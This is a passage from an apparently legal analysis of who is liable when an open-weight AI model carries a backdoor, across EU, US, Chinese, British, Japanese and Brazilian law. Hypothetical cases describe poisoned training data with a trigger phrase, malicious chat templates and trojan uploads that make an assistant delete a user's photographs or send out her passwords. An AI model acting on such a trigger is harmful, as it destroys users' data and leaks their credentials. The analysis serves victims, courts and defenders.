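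In most American courts, her claim that the hub should have removed the file would fail. Section 230 would protect the hub even though it knew about the trojan (*Zeran*) and the harmful information was a program (*Green*). She could not rely on *Anderson*, because she searched for the model. Her best claim is that the hub should have put a warning on the page. In the Ninth Circuit, she could rely on *Internet Brands*, but she would have to persuade the court that a hub has a duty to warn its visitors and that she would have heeded the warning. If the page had wrongly displayed a "no threats found" label, she could sue over the hub's own statement, and Section 230 would be much less of an obstacle.

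If she lived in Germany and sued there, the hub would probably lose its protection under the DSA, because a match to known malware makes the illegality apparent and ten days is too long to leave the file online. She would still have to prove negligence under German law, but that would not be difficult if the hub had ignored its own scanner. If she had downloaded the file an hour after the alert, the hub might still be protected, because it would have had little time to act. In most American courts, the removal claim would fail whether she downloaded the file after an hour or after nine days.

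If the alert had concerned the weights, the German and American results would be much closer, because nearly all such alerts would probably be false alarms. The hub would likely keep its protection in Germany. Even if an American court found Section 230 inapplicable, it would be unlikely to call the hub careless for running a second test before acting.

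## Proving the cause and recovering the loss

The customer starts with missing photographs and an assistant that otherwise works normally. The integrator's name is on the assistant, so she knows at least one company to sue. To claim against anyone further up the supply chain, she must find out which model file the assistant ran, who published it and where the backdoor was added.

### Identifying the copy

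The best evidence is the file on her computer, so somebody should copy the disk before she reinstalls the assistant or it updates itself. A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from its entire contents, so changing a single byte changes the code. If her file's fingerprint matches that of the file on the engineer's page, she has the engineer's version. The download date can matter too, because publishers replace files. Mir2k replaced clean templates with malicious ones on 26 November, and a victim's copy would show whether they had downloaded it before or after the change.

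A matching fingerprint shows where a copy came from, but not who put the backdoor in it. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check, adds a little more evidence. In Case D, a laboratory that signs its releases with a key kept away from its hub account could point out that the thief's file has no valid signature. But someone who backdoors a model can sign the result just as validly as an honest publisher, as Liu and Tsai note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). The laboratory's signature on its own weights also doesn't cover the engineer's compressed version. And signatures help only if someone checks them. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but checking the signatures at download is still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

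Repeating the compression and comparing the result with the published file is a stronger test. A byte-for-byte match would prove that the engineer added nothing at that step. It would not clear the laboratory, because weights that were already poisoned would also produce a match. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models and found that none recorded all the settings needed to repeat the compression. But when they supplied two missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. An engineer could therefore secure this evidence with almost no effort by recording her settings.

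### Working out a model's ancestry

A model's page has a field for naming its parent model, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a count in which more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face named no parent. Their own tool compares samples of a suspect model's weights with samples from 37 well-known base models. In a test on 13 models with documented parents, it picked the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. A tool that raises false alarms in almost 3 percent of such comparisons on average could also raise none in 107 by luck. Bin Adil and Aamir claim only that weights can be "statistically consistent" with descent from another model, and they concede that someone who rearranges the weights to evade detection can defeat most of the tool's measurements.

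A court may also need to know which of two related models came first. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a method that separated related from unrelated models without error on its main test sets, but the method gives a pair the same score in either order. A model fits the text it was trained on unusually well, and its descendants inherit this fit. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) uses this to infer the order. Given the training examples, its method identified the correct parent for 74 percent of models, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing in a family of seven. The method assumes that the investigator has every model in the family, and it cannot handle merged models.

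The 74 percent figure is an average over 25 families that the researchers built themselves, and it may not hold for the engineer's model. So although it is above 50 percent, it may not meet the usual standard in an American civil case, where the claimant has to show that something is more likely than not. It is a good reason to investigate further.

An expert can use ancestry tests to identify which models to examine, but the tests can't show who introduced a backdoor. Once she knows the trigger, she can try it on each ancestor to see where the backdoor first appears. Even if it first appears in the engineer's version, the engineer may be innocent, because somebody could have poisoned her letters or stolen her login.

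Tracing the cause further back requires the training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a method for tracing a code-completion model's malicious output to the fine-tuning examples most likely to have caused it. A similar method might identify the contractor's batch in Case A. But malicious publishers are unlikely to disclose their data, as *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) points out. An honest laboratory may have to disclose its data if a court orders it.

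This investigation takes time, but the customer need not lose her claim because of the delay. Under Article 16 of the PLD, she has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the business she can hold liable.

### Linking the backdoor to the loss

Even a proven backdoor may not have deleted these photographs. Models without backdoors also sometimes follow instructions in hostile emails, and people delete their own files by accident. An expert can test whether the backdoor was the cause by replaying the contractor's email on a copy of the assistant, with and without the trigger phrase. If the assistant deletes files in 48 of 50 runs with the phrase and in one of 50 without it, the backdoor is almost certainly the cause. If it deletes files in 20 of 50 runs either way, the backdoor made no difference. The customer would then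 still have a good claim against the integrator, whose assistant is dangerous in any case, but a much weaker one against the laboratory.

The replay requires a record of what the assistant received and did. De Gregorio (2025) observes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that when people run open-weight models themselves, their activity often goes unrecorded, which makes misuse hard to trace. An integrator can fix this by having its assistant keep a log on the user's computer.

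Stolen passwords are harder to trace than deleted photographs because copying a password leaves the original in place. The same password may also have leaked earlier from an online shop. The customer's claim is much stronger if the log shows the assistant sending the password out, or if she used it nowhere else.

### Disclosure and presumptions in European courts

Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive helps a claimant when the evidence she needs is on somebody else's servers. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Under recital 42, this can include new documents that the defendant compiles from information it already holds. The laboratory might therefore have to list its contractors and the text each one delivered. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate,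 and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. A demand for all of the laboratory's training data would probably fail, but one for a single contractor's batch should succeed.

Article 9 applies only between the parties to the case, and recital 43 leaves evidence held by anyone else to national law. If the customer sues only the integrator, she can't use Article 9 to get the laboratory's records or the hub's upload logs. If the hub is based in the United States, she could try 28 U.S.C. § 1782, which lets federal courts order people there to supply evidence for foreign lawsuits. Defendants can use Article 9 too, so she may have to let the integrator's expert examine her computer.

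Under Article 10, the court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned, as when an assistant that should be sorting its owner's email deletes her photographs instead. Once the customer has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of such a defect. This presumption helps a customer whose files were deleted more than one whose passwords were stolen, because password theft has many common causes.

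A further presumption helps the customer where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals to the EU directive give machine learning as an example of such complexity and state that she need not explain how the AI system works, so she would not have to prove how the contractor's examples changed billions of weights.

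The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a log showing that the customer emptied the folder herself. The presumptions also don't establish who the manufacturer is. A court will not presume that the model in the assistant descends from the laboratory's, so the customer needs evidence of this to hold the laboratory liable.

### Discovery and experts in American courts

An American claimant gets fewer presumptions but can demand more documents. In discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange evidence, she can obtain relevant records, question the laboratory's engineers under oath and subpoena the hub even if she isn't suing it. But her complaint must first state facts that make the claim plausible, which is difficult if she knows only that her photographs are gone. At trial, section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* allows a jury to infer a defect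 if the incident was of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes and did not result solely from other causes.

The judge must then decide whether to admit her expert's testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested an expert's method, how often it errs and whether other specialists accept it. Bin Adil and Aamir have published their data and error counts, which would help, but their test covered only 13 models and the tool is only a few months old. A demonstration of the trigger would be much easier to defend, because the jury can watch the assistant delete files when the phrase appears and leave them alone when it doesn't.

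An expert could easily cost more than a court would award one customer for their photographs. If the backdoor affected several hundred people, a consumer association in the EU could bring a representative action for all of them and pay for a single expert report. An American class action can also spread the cost, unless the assistant's terms require customers to arbitrate individually.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

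The PLD's rules on evidence don't apply to negligence claims. The European Union's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have given negligence claimants some similar help, but it was never adopted.

Article 3 of the proposal would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to preserve evidence and disclose it before a lawsuit began. Courts could also have ordered disclosure from a provider or user who was not being sued, if the claimant had first made proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. But an assistant that sorts a household's email is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 3 would have done little for the customer in Case A.

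Article 4 would have helped her more. It would have required courts to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did, if the link was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. If an integrator shipped a stranger's chat template without reading it, the customer would still have had to prove that this was careless and that the model's output caused her loss, but not that the carelessness led to that output. The presumption would not have helped her against the engineer in Case B, who did nothing careless.

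Businesses would probably have gained the most from the proposal. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), it covered companies as well as individuals, and any type of damage that national law recognises. The PLD covers neither companies nor most financial losses. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises the proposal for its vague thresholds and leaving the meaning of fault to national law, but concludes that withdrawing it hurts victims more than businesses.

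The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its AI liability proposal, and published the formal notice that October (EAPIL, 2025, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*). The European Parliament's legal affairs committee then declined to challenge the decision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of Parliament demanded a new AI liability law, while the centre-right called for less regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, a negligence claim over a backdoor depends on each country's evidence rules.

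### When a criminal's act contributes to the harm

Every defendant will argue that a criminal caused the loss. Article 13(1) of the PLD rules out that defence for the manufacturer of a defective product, and recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is very close to a contractor sending a trigger phrase. But the customer's own carelessness can reduce her compensation. An integrator might argue this if the assistant asked whether to delete 9,000 photographs and she clicked "yes".

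A manufacturer has a better defence if the criminal created the defect after the product went on the market. Whether an integrator can use that defence in Case D depends on how its assistant gets the model. Suppose the assistant automatically downloads the newest version from the laboratory's page, and a thief replaces the file a year after the customer bought the assistant. The defect arose later, but the integrator had arranged for the laboratory to supply new versions. The file was therefore probably within the integrator's control, in which case Article 11(2) removes the defence. If the assistant had accepted only a version that the integrator had checked, it would have rejected the thief's file.

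American courts ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A crime that nobody could have expected may be a superseding cause, which relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. The defendant usually remains liable if the risk of that crime is what made their conduct careless. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 employees from a medical centre's computers. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the theft did not relieve the employer of its duty, because the employer had allegedly stored the data in a way that left it open to theft. At that stage, the court had to assume that the employees' allegations were true (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2018).

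An integrator that lets an unread template run commands looks much like that employer. The laboratory in Case C is closer to the fertiliser companies in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999). In that case, a federal appeals court held that the manufacturers were not liable for the bomb that terrorists made from fertiliser and exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993. This comparison would not help the laboratory in Case A, because its model already contained the backdoor when the laboratory released it.

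Even if the crime doesn't defeat the claim, it may reduce what an American victim receives. Some states let a jury assign part of the blame to a criminal who isn't in court. In a 1998 case about a murder that followed an emergency call, Arizona's supreme court upheld a verdict that assigned 75 percent of the fault to the city and 25 percent to the killer. If an Arizona jury blamed the contractor for 70 percent of a $10,000 loss, the customer could collect only $3,000 from the integrator. Florida's supreme court refused in 1997 to let a careless shop owner shift blame to a gunman, although the state's legislature has since changed the rule for property owners. Under the PLD, the customer would get the full amount.

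### Claims against the attacker

The attacker is liable for all losses, including those the customer can't claim from anyone else. Planting a backdoor to steal passwords is a crime throughout the EU, and national law makes people pay for harm they cause deliberately. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act provides for civil and criminal penalties, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) explains. A private claim under the act usually requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and the victim must sue within two years. The act expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software, so the customer can't use it against the laboratory or the engineer.

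These rights are often worth very little. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent in the JFrog case or the criminal behind the fake Qwen2 models. An attacker the police find may live in a country that won't enforce the judgment or may have spent the money, and liability insurance doesn't normally cover deliberate crimes. A criminal conviction can help if the court orders the offender to repay victims or the police have seized stolen cryptocurrency.

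The contractor in Case A is the most promising of these defendants, because the laboratory has a contract and invoices with a name on them. If the contractor was a company whose employee planted the examples, the company itself may have assets. The company would probably argue that the employee acted for his own purposes, and whether that defence succeeds depends on the country.

### A person who loses family photographs

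Suppose the customer is a German woman who lost twelve years of family photographs. She pays €1,500 to a data-recovery firm, which retrieves two-thirds of them. The thief also uses her passwords to take €900 from her bank account.

The PLD covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. She can therefore claim the €1,500. She would have no material loss if she had a backup and could restore everything for free. If she had used some of the photographs to advertise a pottery business, she could not claim for those, because recital 22 excludes data with any professional use. The PLD excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for work, so she could still claim for damage to her laptop.

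The photographs that the firm could not retrieve matter most to her, but they have almost no legal value. The PLD leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law, and German courts rarely award money for sentimental value. In 1984, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the owner of a destroyed home-made model boat to claim only its market value. A French court might award her more, because French courts have compensated people for grief over a dead animal since a 1962 case about a racehorse. She could also claim for psychological harm under the PLD, but only if it was serious enough for doctors to recognise it as a medical condition.

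She can't recover the stolen €900 under the PLD. Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss and privacy violations as grounds for a claim, and recital 20 distinguishes a data leak from destroyed data. She has a better chance of recovering it from her bank, because EU law generally requires banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise unless she was grossly negligent. The bank might dispute this if the assistant made the payment using access she had given it. She could also bring a contract claim against the integrator.

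The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people claim compensation, including for distress, from organisations that mishandle their personal data. If the integrator's servers processed her email, she could bring a claim under the GDPR. If the assistant ran entirely on her own computer, the integrator may never have handled her data, and the laboratory and the engineer didn't.

An American customer would face a dispute over whether photographs stored as data are property, because strict product liability requires physical injury or damage to property other than the product. In a 2003 insurance case involving AOL, a federal appeals court held that computer data was not tangible property. A court could decide differently in a product liability case, since deleting a file alters the disk it was on, but she would still have trouble putting a price on the photographs.

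### A firm whose customers' credentials are stolen

Suppose a travel agency with twelve employees runs the same assistant in its office, and the contractor's phrase makes the model send out the login details of 8,000 customers. The agency spends €40,000 investigating the theft and notifying those customers, and 500 of them each claim €100.

The agency can't use the PLD because it is a company. Its customers are individuals, but the directive doesn't cover the leak of their credentials. They can still sue the agency under the GDPR. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax authority, the Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as damage. The Court added that a hack does not by itself prove poor security, but that the organisation must show that its precautions were appropriate. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be reasonable for merely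 losing control of data scraped from Facebook. At that rate, the 500 claims would cost the agency €50,000, bringing its total loss to €90,000.

The agency will want to recover this money from the integrator. The contract probably limits damages, perhaps to the yearly fee of €3,000, though German courts often reject such limits in standard terms when a supplier breaches one of its central obligations. The GDPR lets the agency recover a share from the integrator only if the integrator also processed the data. An integrator therefore takes on this risk if it runs the model on its own servers instead of selling a purely local assistant.

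The chance of winning a negligence claim against the laboratory depends heavily on the country. German law does not generally compensate purely financial loss caused by negligence, and the agency's loss falls into that category because the thief left its own data intact. French law has no such general exclusion, so a French agency could recover if it proved that the laboratory was careless and that the loss was sufficiently direct.

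Most American states have a similar obstacle, the economic loss rule, which the law firm Duane Morris describes as precluding tort claims for purely monetary loss. *Dittman* made an exception in Pennsylvania where the defendant had breached a duty that did not come from a contract. In the same year, the federal appeals court in Chicago applied Illinois and Missouri law and refused to let banks recover their costs from a supermarket chain after hackers stole card details from the chain. The agency's claim against a laboratory it has never dealt with would probably fail in states that follow the same approach as Illinois and Missouri. *Dittman* would help an agency in Pennsylvania, but the agency's own customers could also cite the ruling against it.

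### Joint liability and victims whom nobody compensates

Where two or more businesses are liable under the PLD for the same damage, Article 12 allows the victim to recover the full amount from any one of them. The 400 German households that lost €600,000 between them could collect all of it from the integrator, even if the laboratory was mostly to blame. They would not have to work out each business's share of the liability or pursue a company in another country.

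If the integrator then sought recourse under Article 14 and a German court held the laboratory 80 percent responsible, the integrator would recover €480,000, unless a valid licence term or waiver prevented this. If the laboratory were insolvent, the integrator would recover nothing. Under joint liability, therefore, the integrator, not the households, bears the risk that the laboratory is insolvent. In American states that have abolished joint liability, each defendant pays only its own share, and the victim loses whatever an insolvent defendant can't pay.

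The PLD's joint liability does not extend to people outside the directive. If the engineer in Case B had ignored a warning about the laboratory's model, she could be liable in negligence for the same damage, but national law would decide whether the integrator could claim a contribution from her.

Some victims will have no one to sue. Suppose a man downloads the poisoned copy in Case C himself, and it deletes his photographs. The attacker has disappeared, the laboratory's release was clean, and the hub removed the file promptly. Article 8(5) of the PLD allows, but does not require, member states to compensate such victims of defective products through existing or new schemes, preferably ones not funded by public money. Most existing funds for crime victims concentrate on violent crime and would not pay for lost data. A better model might be the guarantee funds that EU countries have for people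 injured by unidentified drivers, which motor insurers typically finance. A similar fund for software victims would need someone to pay into it.

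## How China, the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil would assign responsibility

Some claims over a backdoored model will fall outside EU and American law, because people all over the world download open-weight models and Chinese laboratories make many of the most popular ones. A victim in China, the United Kingdom, Japan or Brazil needs to know whether strict liability covers downloaded software, whether a free release is exempt, and what a hub must know before it has to act. Brazilian law would help victims most, and Japanese law would probably help them least.

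### China

Under Article 1202 of China's Civil Code, a producer is liable for damage from a defective product without proof of fault, and Article 1203 lets the victim claim from the seller instead. The code does not define "product", so lawyers turn to the older Product Quality Law, which covers goods processed or manufactured for sale. Neither statute mentions software, and Chinese scholars disagree about whether a program counts as a product, let alone a file of weights.

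Neither statute exempts open-source software, but a laboratory could argue that it never made its free weights for sale. Customers usually reply that the free model attracts buyers for a paid one, but that reply is weaker in China than under the PLD, which expressly covers products supplied for free. An integrator that sells an assistant can't use the laboratory's argument. Either company could plead that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence much like the European one.

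If strict liability fails, the customer must prove fault. Just Security infers from one Chinese ruling that modifying and commercialising an open-source model can turn a neutral technology provider into an active contributor to infringement. By that reasoning, the engineer who publishes her model for free is less likely to be found liable than an integrator that adapts it and sells the result.

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must also follow the government's 2023 Interim Measures, which require them to use foundation models from lawful sources. An integrator that built a counterfeit release into its product would struggle to show that it complied, and the breach could support a finding of fault. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop models without offering the public a service, so a laboratory that only publishes weights can argue that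 it is not covered.

Under Article 1195 of China's Civil Code, a person whose rights an upload infringes can notify the hub, giving preliminary evidence and their real identity. If the hub then fails to take the necessary measures, it is jointly liable with the uploader for the additional harm. Under Article 1197, a hub that knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing is jointly liable even without notice.

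In 2024, courts in Hangzhou applied these rules to a website that hosts models and held it liable for contributing to copyright infringement. Its users had trained and shared adapters that draw the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The courts held the site liable partly because the character was famous and the site displayed his pictures prominently. A backdoor in weights is far harder to notice than a famous character, so a victim could rarely prove that a site should have known about one before somebody reported it.

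China's Cybersecurity Law bars anyone from supplying application software that contains malicious programs. A download service that knows a user has done so must stop distributing the software, keep records and report it to the authorities. Whether weights alone count as application software is debatable, but the law much more clearly covers a trojan attached to a model file, like the ones Mir2k uploaded.

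China has no general AI law. Scholars have written drafts, but the two best-known have no legal effect, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Article 19 of one, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), would have the state encourage open-source developers to allocate responsibility by agreement. Like a licence disclaimer, such an agreement would not bind the customer. The other, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, comes from a project led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and includes a safe harbour from liability for generative AI.

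### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products. The act implemented a 1985 EU directive and remains in force after Brexit. It defines a product as goods or electricity, and Pinsent Masons describes the regime as applying to physical products. In 1996 a Court of Appeal judge suggested that a disk carrying a program counts as goods but the program alone does not. In 2021, in a case that began in England, the EU's Court of Justice held that downloaded software could be goods under a different law, which covers sales agents. It is unclear how a British court would classify a downloaded assistant under the 1987 act.

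If the weights are a product, giving them away is not a defence, because the act treats a gift as a form of supply. But a producer has a defence if it supplied the product outside any business and without a view to profit. That protects the engineer in Case B but not a laboratory that releases free models to win customers.

The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for an official review, describes the UK's product liability act as "no longer fit for purpose". On 8 October 2026 the Commission provisionally proposed reforms, which are set out in its *Product liability*. Products would include software and AI systems, and a download would count as supply. Victims could claim for destroyed data and, where the evidence was exceptionally difficult, benefit from a rebuttable presumption of defect. Some online marketplaces could also be liable. The Commission would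 keep the existing defences, updated for digital products, and its list of key proposals contains no separate exemption for open-source software. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so any new statute is probably some way off. Northern Ireland, however, is due to implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

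For now, a British customer's best claim is probably in contract. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, even if the seller was careful. Section 46 also covers free content supplied under a contract. If the content damages the consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the trader must repair it or compensate the consumer. Family photographs on a laptop are digital content, so the customer does not have to show that data is property.

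She has no contract with the laboratory and would have to sue it in negligence. English law rarely makes one person liable for another's deliberate crime, but it makes an exception for someone who created a source of danger that the criminal then used. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on unsettled points of English law, thinks AI developers could be liable on this basis. In Case A, the exception might cover a laboratory that trained on a contractor's text without reading it. It would not cover the laboratory in Case C, because the attacker created the danger.

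In Britain, hubs can still use the defence in Regulation 19 of the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002, which came from the EU's E-Commerce Directive. It protects hosts on almost the same terms as Article 6 of the DSA, but British courts do not have to follow the Court of Justice's 2026 rulings on active hosts.

The Online Safety Act 2023 adds regulatory duties for services that host user uploads. Those uploads include "data of any description", which seems wide enough to cover weights. Services must take particular care to prevent certain offences, including the supply of articles for use in fraud, and a password-stealing model could be such an article. The regulator, Ofcom, can impose fines, but the act gives the customer no general right to damages. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) reports that one side complains that Ofcom interprets the act too narrowly and the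 other that its scope is unclear.

Political pressure is shifting towards the companies that make software. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticises how freely powerful AI developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. The government also promised, in one bullet point of its 166-page October budget document, to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

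### Japan

Japan's Product Liability Act defines a product as a manufactured or processed movable. According to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), the act therefore does not apply to AI or other software, though it does apply to a physical product with software inside. A customer who downloads the assistant has no strict liability claim, but if her neighbour's household robot runs the same poisoned model and knocks over a television, the neighbour can claim against the robot's manufacturer.

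Model weights are not a product under Japanese law, so their publisher needs no open-source exemption from strict liability. The main risk is negligence, and METI's guidance on it is of limited use for open-weight models. METI's study group did not discuss open-source AI, or cases in which the developer, the provider and the business user are three separate companies, and courts are free to disagree with the guidance.

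Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, the victim must show that the defendant could have foreseen the damage and failed in a duty to avoid it. METI, the economy ministry, advises that following the government's AI Guidelines for Business helps a defendant's case but does not decide it. An integrator that had assessed the risk of poisoned templates and checked for them would therefore have a stronger defence than one that had never considered the risk.

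METI also distinguishes AI that assists a human decision from AI that people rely on to act in their place. When a person makes the final decision, that decision normally breaks the chain of causation between the AI's output and the damage. METI cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a navigation system down a narrow road and trees scratched the car. The court in Fukushima held that the driver should have judged the road for himself, so the manufacturers were not liable.

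A victim of the Mir2k files would face the same objection, because the trojan ran only if the user executed the command on the screen. The comparison is harsh on the victim, though, since a driver can see branches and most people cannot read a Windows command. METI leaves room for liability where a developer failed to explain something important or ignored a high risk of harm. A customer would have a much stronger case if an assistant deleted files on its own, because no human decision would break the chain of causation.

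A hub that helped an attacker could be jointly liable under Article 719 of Japan's Civil Code. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry concedes that there are few precedents for such liability, but two of them involve defendants who supplied something useful to a wrongdoer. In 2001 the Supreme Court held a karaoke leasing company liable because it had not checked whether its customer had arranged a copyright licence. In 2017 the Tokyo High Court held that a person who leased an office to a fraudulent investment company had negligently aided the fraud. A victim could argue that a hub negligently aided an attacker by continuing to distribute a file after a credible warning.

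Under Japan's law on information platforms, in force under that name since April 2025, a service owes damages for information its users post only if it could technically have stopped the transmission and either knew that the information infringed somebody's rights or knew of the information and had good reason to realise this. It has no general duty to search for infringing information. Japan may eventually reconsider its position on software, because its Consumer Affairs Agency has been studying the new EU directive, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

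### Brazil

Brazil's consumer code of 1990 defines a product as any good, "material or immaterial", so it covers software. Manufacturers and importers are liable for unsafe products regardless of fault, and Article 17 protects everyone the product injures, not only the buyer. The code also entitles consumers to compensation for both moral and financial damage. A Brazilian victim could therefore receive a substantial sum for lost family photographs, which have almost no legal value in Germany.

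The code has no open-source exemption, but it applies only to suppliers who carry on an activity in the market, so it should not cover the engineer in Case B. In a 2012 case about Google's search engine, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions, held that a free service can fall under the code if its provider profits indirectly. The same reasoning would cover a laboratory's free weights if they promote a paid service.

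In Brazil, too, the laboratory in Case A is unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody could have found the backdoor. In 2020 a panel of the same court heard the case of a woman who had become a compulsive gambler while taking a drug for Parkinson's disease. It held that a risk nobody could have known about when the drug went on sale was still a defect, and part of the manufacturer's business risk. Another panel could disagree, but a customer in São Paulo has a much stronger case than one in Berlin.

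Brazil's rules for hubs changed in June 2025. Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, the country's 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for users' content only if it disobeyed a court order. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to three that this was partly unconstitutional (STF, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*). A platform can now be liable after notice, without a court order, for content involving any crime or unlawful act except attacks on a person's honour. Liability after notice had previously been exceptional, according to the free-expression group Artigo 19 (2025).

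The court settled the details on 17 June 2026, according to WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*. Justice Toffoli's text in *Proposta consolidada* makes a notified platform jointly liable with the user unless it shows that, after a careful review, it had reasonable doubt about whether the content was illegal. The same rule applies to accounts reported as inauthentic, which would fit the case of an attacker posing as OpenAI. The ruling never imposes strict liability, but it presumes fault where the platform took money to promote the content, even without a notice.

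A hub's best argument is that it falls under the exception for services that do not interfere in the flow of information, which keep the old protection until a court order. A plain file archive would qualify, but a hub with a trending list might not, and the text sets no threshold for how much interference is too much. Platforms that operate as marketplaces are instead liable under the consumer code, so a hub that sold other people's models would be in a worse position than one that only offered free downloads.

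Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024, but Congress has yet to pass it. The Senate's version would leave consumer claims under the consumer code. In other claims, it would let judges reverse the burden of proof when the victim could not reasonably be expected to explain how the system worked.

### Case C in each country

In one version of Case C, a researcher reports a malicious chat template, the hub leaves the file online for another week, and the integrator downloads it during that week. The assistant then deletes a customer's photographs. The laboratory should escape liability in all four countries because it neither made nor supplied the file.

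| Country | Integrator that sold the assistant | Hub that left the file online |
|---|---|---|
| China | Strictly liable if software is a product; otherwise liable for carelessness | Probably liable jointly with the attacker |
| United Kingdom | Liable in contract; strict product liability is doubtful | Probably loses the hosting defence, but negligence is hard to prove |
| Japan | Liable for carelessness | Possibly liable for negligently aiding the attacker |
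| Brazil | Strictly liable | Probably liable jointly with the attacker, unless it counts as a neutral service |

The customer has a decent claim against the integrator everywhere, because reading the template would have exposed the attack. If the backdoor had been in the weights, a Japanese integrator would probably owe her nothing in tort, while a Brazilian one would still owe her everything. (The Brazilian integrator could blame the attacker, since the code excuses a supplier when the harm is exclusively a third party's fault. But Brazilian courts tend to treat frauds that come with a line of business as the business's own risk, as they do with banks.)

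In China, the hub could object that the report was not a valid notice under Article 1195 because the researcher was not the person whose rights were infringed. This should not protect the hub, because a report that quotes the malicious code gives it knowledge under Article 1197. In Britain, the hub would not owe the customer a duty to protect her merely because it had lost a defence. She would have to persuade a court that the hub, by continuing to supply a file it knew was dangerous, had done more than fail to stop someone else's crime.

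### When the parties are in different countries

Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model with a backdoor, a hobbyist in Osaka compresses it, and an American hub hosts the compressed version. A woman in Munich downloads that version and loses her photographs because of the backdoor. She has no obvious defendant in Germany because no integrator supplied the model to her.

German courts will normally hear a tort claim against a foreign defendant if the harm occurred in Germany. China, Japan and the United States all belong to the Hague convention on serving documents abroad. However, China does not accept service by post, so a request to serve a defendant there has to go through official channels and can take many months.

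The court must then decide which country's law applies. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, a product liability claim is governed by the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was marketed there. A defendant that could not reasonably have foreseen that marketing can insist on the law of its own country. A laboratory that offers a multilingual model worldwide would struggle to show that it could not have foreseen a user in Munich. The hobbyist could argue that uploading a file for fun is not marketing, but the regulation's general rule would then probably apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, which is also Germany. So German law would probably govern both claims, and the hobbyist would be liable only if she had been careless.

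American courts are more reluctant to hear claims against foreigners. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-shearing machine made by an English company injured a worker in New Jersey. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor, but the Supreme Court held that the worker couldn't sue the company in New Jersey because it had not directed its business at that state. A Chinese laboratory could similarly argue that it had made its model available to everyone without targeting any particular state. The argument is weaker if the laboratory also sells access to customers in the victim's state.

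The woman in Munich could instead sue each defendant in that defendant's home country. This makes any judgment easier to enforce, but she can lose the claim by doing so. In the United States, Section 230 would probably apply even though the harm occurred abroad. A federal appeals court applied it in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) to claims over attacks in Israel. A Japanese court applying foreign law to a tort will reject the claim if the conduct would not be a tort under Japanese law. So if the laboratory had been Japanese, she could not have used the PLD's strict liability for software against it in Tokyo.

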